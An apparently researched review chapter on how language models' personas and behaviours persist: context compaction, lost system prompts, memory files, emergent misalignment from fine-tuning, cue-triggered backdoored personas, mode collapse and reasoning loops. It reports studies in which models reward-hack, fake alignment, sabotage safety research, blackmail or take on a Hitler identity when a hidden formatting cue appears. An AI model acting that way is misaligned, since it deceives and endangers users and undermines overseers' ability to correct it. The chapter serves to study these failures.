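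Compaction removes old text from long coding sessions, but *ContextEcho* reports that it does not reliably reset drift. The summary may retain enough of the session's manner or assumptions for the model to continue as before. The assistant's original manner was largely restored by a single insertion designed to anchor it. But the insertion also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, so it seems to set a manner from scratch instead of undoing the session's changes.

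### An agent that lost its name

The system prompt normally repeats such an anchor at every turn, without the user seeing it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated what happens when the anchor disappears. An always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had handled a series of heartbeats, automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether it has anything to do. In February 2026 it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else, and denied that it could reach its user on the chat service Discord, although they were talking there.

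The harness, the software around the model, caused the failure by supplying the description of Paul only at the start of a session. In a logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while all 21 messages of the conversation remained. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats gradually displaced the persona, but with the persona in the system prompt, the failure did not occur in any of 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

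This fault provided a release test on a whole persona, which removed the instruction and kept the text:

| Situation when the user wrote | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt, after 1–15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Persona missing, after 1–15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 |
| Persona missing, after a personal conversation and no heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Persona removed, then restored for the user's message | 0 of 10 |

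A failure meant that the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the channel, or gave a human the standard acknowledgement for a heartbeat. The figure in the third row covers only the first kind of failure. One heartbeat was enough to cause failures in all ten sessions, and fifteen heartbeats caused no more, so the state did not build up with repetition, unlike the flies' alarm under repeated shadows. When Fraile Navarro restored the prompt within a conversation, the agent immediately recognised Paul again in all five sessions, so there is no sign of hysteresis.

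The third row suggests that a personal conversation can keep a persona going after its instruction is gone, but other results make this less certain. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents without the persona prompt showed an obvious identity failure, yet all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. The agents in the third row may also have gone back to identifying as Claude without this being detected, because the scoring was based on outward signs.

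In the original incident, the agent went back to talking as Paul after the user objected. The same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions. Fraile Navarro also tested agents that had apparently recovered by asking them who was speaking. Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona prompt. These counts use scoring that he revised after his coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and Claude. The original scoring gave nearly the same result, with none of 18 answering as Paul compared with 15 of 17.

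The old replies were therefore still in the context, but the persona they were written in had mostly gone. Changing the system prompt also changes the activations for those replies, because the prompt comes first and every later token's keys and values depend on it. The model now processed Paul's words without the description of Paul. The remaining prompt belonged to the harness and its own assistant, so the case involves competing instructions as well as missing ones. None of this was visible in the chat, so the sceptic's "persistent text" has to include everything the software sends to the model.

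The study used one model and one harness, and ran the heartbeats in quick succession. The heartbeats differed from the personal conversation both in content and in being automatic, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Memories that outlive an instruction

An agent with a memory file can retain a change even when a new session starts with an empty conversation. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this by editing an agent's description of itself. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one for concise and decisive answers. While the edited description was in force, the agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to save. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories. A second model scored answers to five difficult workplace decisions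 for how strongly they showed the edited style:

| Self-description | Memories | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Saved under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Saved under the edited description | 5.4 |

The score had risen by 5 points and remained 3.4 points above its starting level, so 68 per cent of the change survived. Tallam calls this share a hysteresis ratio, but hysteresis requires a comparison under the same input, and here one agent had memories and the other had none. The memories also recorded that users liked quick, confident answers, and an agent that had always had the original description might respond to them in the same way. Testing this would require a fifth group with the original description throughout and memories of the same users.

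A follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far their answers moved in meaning from the original ones. After the description was restored, the answers were still on average 78 and 80 per cent as far from the originals as they had been under the edited description. These figures are hard to interpret because the memories this time were 50 general technical questions with short answers, all written in advance. None came from the period of the edited description, so the remaining distance may only show that 50 short answers in the context change how a model writes. GPT-4o mini's answers did become shorter, from an average of 1,580 characters at the start to 575 after the restoration.

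Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of a changed context. Clearing the memory as well would not help much, because the model's provider keeps nothing between calls. With the original description and an empty memory, the model would receive the same input as at the start, and any remaining difference would be due to chance. For an agent whose weights do not change, persistence across sessions therefore depends on which records the software loads.

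### Persistent or self-sustaining

Paul's instructions and Tallam's memory file maintain a state only because the software supplies them again at every turn. A self-sustaining state would have to produce whatever maintains it, as when dwelling worms release serotonin, which suppresses roaming and keeps them dwelling.

The cache of a standard transformer cannot keep renewing a signal by itself. When a new token reads an old entry at some layer, the result passes to the next layer up, so any copy the new token stores sits higher in the network than the original entry. In a model with 80 layers, a signal can therefore be copied from token to token fewer than 80 times. Later tokens can keep reading the original entry, so the signal may last much longer than that, but nothing renews the entry. The signal can return to the bottom of the network only through the output, when the model produces a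 token and the next forward pass begins with it. Models such as Qwen3.5-4B can also update a memory within the same layer, but new material still reaches that memory only from the layers below.

If a persona sustains itself during a conversation, it must do so through text that the model writes and later reads, either in the conversation or in files. An experimenter could test for this by deleting the trigger, then removing the oldest remaining reply each time the model writes a new one and rebuilding the cache at every step. The user's messages would have to be neutral and fixed in advance, because a user who mirrors the model could keep the persona going. After enough turns, the context would contain no reply written while the trigger was present. A persona that depended on those replies would have faded as they were removed, so one that remained would have renewed itself through the model's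 later output.

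## Shifts written into a model's weights

Training can also put a persona into a model's weights, where deleting text won't remove it. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley found by accident. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment, asked it about its alignment, and got the reply that it was misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about programming.

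Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second contained the same insecure code, they suggested that the assistant's apparent intention matters. An assistant looks malicious when it hides flaws in a customer's program, but not when a teacher has asked for them. The persona selection model would predict this result.

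The second control has held up less well in later studies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on its data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like the training requests. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found no benefit from the teaching version in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on plain insecure code.

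### Which models and which questions

Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. By this measure, Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

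Training on bad advice often causes more misalignment than training on insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), four open models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Training on good advice in the same fields produced misaligned answers at most 0.4 per cent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 27 to 35 per cent on a broader set of 168 questions after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

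Some models hardly change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001.

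Training data explains part of the disagreement, since Domingues and colleagues' models also gave practically no misaligned answers to the eight questions after training on insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein also found a strong link with model size after training on medical data, so the matter isn't settled. Qwen3.8-27B may be a special case because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the fine-tuning method didn't change the corresponding part of the other 48.

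The same fine-tuned model can also behave differently from one question to the next. One of the models Nadaf tested never gave misaligned answers to some questions but gave them nearly half the time to others. Some of this variation predates the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the activations each question produced before fine-tuning.

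### The toxic persona

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied GPT-4o's internals to find out why training it on insecure code can also lead it to praise dictators. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) begins by showing that the effect doesn't depend on code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and subtle errors produced slightly more of it than obvious ones.

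Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, without showing it examples of how a bad adviser talks. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number and carries very little information about character, which suggests that the model already had such a character to draw on.

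To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million entries. The search went as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle of GPT-4o while it processed pre-training text.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned versions.
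3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
4. They examined the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers.

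Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and they have different effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. "Evil" is therefore a rough label for a mixture of features whose proportions depend on the training data.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* extended the search to four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after the most effective fine-tuning. In a misaligned Llama, strengthening a single assistant-identity feature cut the rate of misaligned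 answers from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent.

The same researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. Stories about villains and accounts of domination and control ranked near the top. But training on the documents themselves, even after the researchers tidied them into questions and answers, never produced much misalignment without also making the model incoherent. New question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents worked better, with up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers in Gemma 3. Pairs written from random documents produced 4.0 per cent, so both the villainous content and the form of the text matter. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, and that text in the assistant's own format does this more efficiently.

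### Fine-tuning as a constant push

If the persona is already there, fine-tuning may only need to turn it up. Suppose training makes the network add the same vector $b$ to its activations on every forward pass, and $b$ points along a persona direction $v$:

$$h' = h + b, \qquad b = \alpha v$$

This is steering with strength $\alpha$, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, but nobody can switch it off. The model would have something like a permanent mood that affects its response to every input.

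Such a mood need not show in every answer. In the earlier calculation, a persona starts at log-odds of −6.9, a probability of 0.1 per cent, and each example in the prompt adds 0.7. If training adds a constant 5.5, the persona starts at −1.4, or about 20 per cent, so four answers in five will still be normal. But two examples in the prompt will now bring the persona to even odds, while the original model needed ten.

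Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that the effect of fine-tuning is often close to adding a constant vector to the model's activations. They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always picking the riskier of two options, changing only one layer. Then they measured what the training had added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions lay along a single line. When they extracted this direction and added it as a fixed vector, it reproduced the fine-tuned model's generalisation to new questions, though less well and less reliably.

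None of their tasks involved emergent misalignment. For persona traits, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the further fine-tuning shifts a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model shows the trait.

The simplification fails in several ways. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to a layer's output. In its simplest form the correction is

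$$\Delta h = (a \cdot x)\, b,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$. The direction is always $b$, but the size depends on the input. If $a \cdot x$ is 3 for a request about code and 0.1 for one about cooking, the push is thirty times stronger in the first case, and "permanent mood" is a poor description. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a dependence of this kind. Training moved the activations for a new question in much the same way as those for the training data when the original model already represented the two similarly.

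Even a constant vector can have an effect that depends on the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained one that made Gemma choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the attention layers respond to, which makes no difference unless the prompt contains the trigger.

Some fine-tuning also makes changes that a single direction can't fully capture. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors gave models most of the improvement in mathematics that full training did, but models usually needed LoRA to close the gap.

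Nadaf tested the idea on misalignment. He had the original Qwen process identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, and extracted a few persona directions from the difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45 per cent of the time. Blocking them throughout training on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Blocking them in the finished model removed only about a third of the misalignment, but it should have worked too if training had merely added a fixed vector along these directions. The preventive result is also weakened because the model blocked during training didn't learn to give bad advice, so the block may have stopped it from learning any bad character at all.

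### Reversing the shift

A shift along one direction should be easy to reverse, but the reversal can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent within 35 steps, or about 120 examples. Training on correct but unrelated health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good examples mainly seem to suppress the broad persona without undoing the habit of writing insecure code that produced it.

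Developers may also be able to stop training before the shift happens. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance.

### Cheating that spreads

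Developers train models on some tasks with flawed tests, and a model can then learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in this way on coding tasks also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users (as summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow.

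Jose and Stastny repeated this with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by a trick such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The tests for misalignment included chances to blackmail someone who could prevent a new monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Blackmailing or framing someone is an action, so it is better evidence of a changed effective objective than an unpleasant answer about dinner guests.

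With a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", Llama cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. The persona selection model easily explains this result, because cheating with permission is not evidence of bad character. It less easily explains another experiment, in which Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as useful to developers. Llama then defended this view even in debate, yet after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. Evidently, what a model says about cheating does not determine how the training generalises.

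Results vary between laboratories. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. OpenAI's models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment on their main test.

### Personas that wait for a cue

Inoculation and benign training may also hide a persona instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. In another version, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. That model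 answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Benign training after the bad training worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the Python format was 0.41 per cent, though still about ten times the rate without that format.

Researchers can also build such a persona deliberately. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 facts about Hitler's life, and attached the same unusual formatting instruction to every fact. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when the prompt included that instruction, it could take on Hitler's identity and become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, the model's goals depended on the year given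 in the prompt.

These are the clearest cases of goals that change with context, since the weights stay the same and only a single line of the prompt differs. The cue makes the change more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time with the cue, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

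The researchers then tried to prevent the persona by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This worked well in most of the ten versions they trained, as long as the prompt was absent afterwards. When they put it back, the model answered nearly every question about its name with "Hitler". An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, so the model seems to react partly to the prompt's wording and not just its meaning.

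### A state or a temperament

Some of the measured misalignment may come from fine-tuning damaging the models' general abilities. In Domingues and colleagues' models, the share of coherent answers fell by as much as 27 percentage points after fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also lost nearly 7 points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Discarding incoherent answers reduces the problem, but a less capable model will also make more false statements, and some of those will count as deception or hallucination. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because matched training on good answers had almost no such effect, and other models became misaligned while losing little ability.

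The idea that training on bad data gives a model a single evil character is harder to defend. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security versions gave harmful answers about as readily as the first group. If training had produced a character with broadly coherent values, each version should identify itself correctly, but half of them apparently don't.

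Another objection is that new weights give a model a new disposition, not a new state. In the mouse, the level of activity along the line attractor is a state, while the attractor's time constant, which differs from animal to animal, is closer to temperament. Fine-tuning resembles a change of temperament because it alters the system itself and not just its current activity. The shift is persistent, since it outlasts the training that caused it, but it isn't self-sustaining, because weights don't decay and so nothing has to maintain them.

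The constant push blurs this distinction, because a permanent mood is hard to tell from a temperament. Cue-dependent personas also blur it, because training gives the model a lasting disposition to adopt a different persona, and a cue then triggers that persona for at least as long as the cue remains in the text. We don't know whether the persona would outlast the cue, because Dubiński and colleagues kept the cue in place while they questioned the model.

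An animal's temperament also keeps changing with experience. A dog that has learned to fear people may slowly come to trust a patient owner, because its brain keeps learning from how they treat it. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so a kind user can change how it behaves in the current conversation but not in the next one. However, its developer can restore the old temperament exactly by loading a copy of the weights saved before the bad training, which no owner can do for a dog.

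## Mode collapse, loops and settled conversations

Training can also narrow what a model produces without changing its character. A user who asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee may get the same joke five times. Researchers call this mode collapse. "Mode" here is the statistical term for the most common value, not a distinct internal state. People also use "collapse" to describe a model losing randomness during reinforcement learning or getting stuck repeating a sentence. These three problems have different causes, and a model can have one without the others.

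### Why trained models give the same answer

Part of the cause may be the people whose ratings guide the training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that a base model found more likely tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They call this typicality bias and write the reward, leaving out noise, as

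$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

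Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 7, and the trained model gives them 97, 3 and 0.2 per cent. The measured values of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. But they are based on the likelihood per token, not of the whole answer, so they are better evidence for the bias than for the amount of sharpening.

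Ratings can't be the only cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

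| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety before any preference training, while training on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct model started from that less varied version, and fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40 per cent of what Think had lost. The loss is therefore partly reversible and seems to depend heavily on how varied the examples are. The loss is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the answers they are meant to match.

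A model can also get better as its output becomes less varied. Some of the variety that Olmo lost was wrong answers. In story writing, both Think and Instruct went from about seven distinct kinds of story per prompt to fewer than three, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

### Whether the variety is gone or only hidden

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it. When they switched off Think's written reasoning, its accuracy fell on hard tasks but its answers remained just as similar. This shows that the reasoning format doesn't cause the similarity, but a different prompt might still restore variety.

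In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five answers and a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was when the user asked for one answer at a time. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not matter much, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once without probabilities works about as well, or better.

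*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives further evidence that the weights still retain the range of possible answers, along with a very strong tendency to give one of them when a user asks for only one. On prompts that called for an even choice between options, more than 94 per cent of calls produced the same option, although the models could describe the distribution they failed to follow. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 units of log-odds, or about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

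Different models may also favour the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, produced just two main clusters of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in only 13.6 per cent, behind sculptors and pickpockets. Many rarer images also appeared, such as glaciers and candles. The models share a favourite, but even an ordinary prompt produces some alternatives.

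The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any two answers on one subject look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still exceeded the original study's similarity threshold, so some real similarity remains, though pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often. Neither study included human answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of the similarity is peculiar to AI.

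### Entropy loss during reinforcement learning

Entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent, and zero if one has a probability of 100 per cent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop through which reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new kinds of success and reinforces an even narrower set. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. If one solution gets a reward of 1 and another gets 1.01, the best policy always gives the second. If both get exactly 1, every mixture of the two has the same average reward,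 so the goal does not favour variety and chance early in training can decide which solution survives.

The loss happens quickly. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models and found that entropy had fallen by 73 per cent after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy closely followed

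$$R = -a e^H + b,$$

which implies a ceiling of $b - a$ once entropy reaches zero. On this account, a model buys performance with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

But models can improve without that trade. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Its accuracy on competition problems kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. Relaxing the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, from 0.2 to 0.28, also prevented the collapse. Models whose entropy collapsed became more confident in both their wrong and right answers.

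Low entropy doesn't necessarily ruin a model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training run in which entropy fell almost to zero early on, but the model solved 71 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. In another run, which used a method designed to prevent entropy collapse, accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. The answers had grown so long that they reached the length limit, usually without stating a result. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same problem. When nearly all of them fail, their rewards are almost identical, so the algorithm has little information it can use to correct the failure.

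### Why collapse can be hard to undo

A simple model of a different part of a network shows how reinforcing whatever is already chosen can make collapse last. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Routers sometimes send nearly everything to the same few. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced the problem to two experts. Each has a score, and the router usually picks the expert with the higher one. The chosen expert's score then rises a little, while both scores slowly decay. The difference $y$ between them follows

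$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h,$$

where $a$ is the reinforcement for being chosen, $\gamma$ is the rate of decay, $T$ is the randomness of the choice and $h$ is any outside advantage of the first expert. Even use of the two experts is stable only if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Above that, any small lead grows.

With $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $T = 0.5$, this equation has the same resting points as the toy switch for roaming and dwelling worms. One expert ends up with about 98 per cent of the tokens. Removing the advantage that first put it ahead changes almost nothing, because the other expert needs an advantage of more than 0.53 to take over. But lowering $a$ below 1 makes an even split the only resting point. Kiselev interprets the penalties that engineers use to balance experts as weakening the feedback or strengthening the forces against it.

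Kiselev's experiments used very small networks. In one network that sent each input to a single expert, weak balancing penalties barely reduced the imbalance, while penalties above a certain size reduced it substantially. He points out that this result agrees with the model only in general terms and does not test its formula.

The same logic may apply when a language model has two equally good ways to solve a problem, since each success makes the model more likely to use the same method again. But the router's rule reinforces a choice whether or not it was good, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only success, so the model can still learn to prefer a better method if it ever tries one.

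### Stuck in the middle of an answer

A model can also get stuck in a loop while its weights stay the same. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as working out a square root to hundreds of digits or analysing a paradox. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62 per cent of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 5 to 7 per cent. Models of every kind repeated strings of digits, but it was mostly reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought, that repeated whole statements.

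A statement loop typically develops as follows:

1. The model reaches an impasse and writes many sentences beginning with words such as "But" or "Wait".
2. It returns to the same few ideas in different words.
3. The wording itself begins to repeat, and entropy drops abruptly towards zero.
4. Attention goes mainly to the very beginning of the text and to the latest tokens. The latest tokens are now copies of one another, which makes another copy more likely.

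A small rise in confidence can greatly prolong a loop. If each token in a 50-token passage has a 99 per cent chance of matching the previous copy, the whole passage repeats unchanged 61 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per token, it does so 99.5 per cent of the time.

Simple classifiers could distinguish looping from normal activations with at least 99 per cent accuracy, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence of a distinct internal state. But the classifiers might only be detecting repetition in the context. The team's early-warning test is more informative. In eight models, a monitor that read the activations caught 64 to 76 per cent of loops before the wording repeated, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal answers.

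The repeated text keeps a loop going, but the model's weights affect how easily it starts. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) compares OpenThinker3-1.5B with its teacher, the larger model whose answers it was trained on. When both always chose the most likely token, the small model looped in 30 per cent of its answers and the teacher almost never looped. The paper's explanation is that the small model learned its teacher's behaviour imperfectly. Choosing tokens more randomly makes loops rarer, but digit loops persist even at an ordinary temperature of 1.

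### Pushing a loop off course

Duan and colleagues call these loops "nearly inescapable", but a loop is an attractor only if the model returns to it after a disturbance. Kaplanski (2026) tested this on milder loops in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. He fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps, a process that usually settled into a recognisable pattern, and inserted text partway through. He clustered the texts by meaning and compared each run with a matching run that had no inserted text.

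About 40 tokens of well-chosen text were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins. This sounds fragile, but two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, purely by chance. Lasting escape was harder and depended on how much text the software kept:

| Outcome at the last step | Latest 12,000 characters kept | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|
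| Knocked out of the original cluster and still outside it | About 36% after 400 tokens | About 50% after 400 tokens, 75–80% after 1,500 |
| Still in the cluster that the insertion moved it to | About 16% | About 50% after 1,500 tokens |

Because the software had usually discarded the inserted text before the last step, the short memory tests whether the change lasts without that text. Few runs were still in the cluster where the insertion had put them, so the model's own later output seldom preserved the change. The bottom row may underestimate how often it did, since Kaplanski identified the new cluster while the inserted text still dominated the context.

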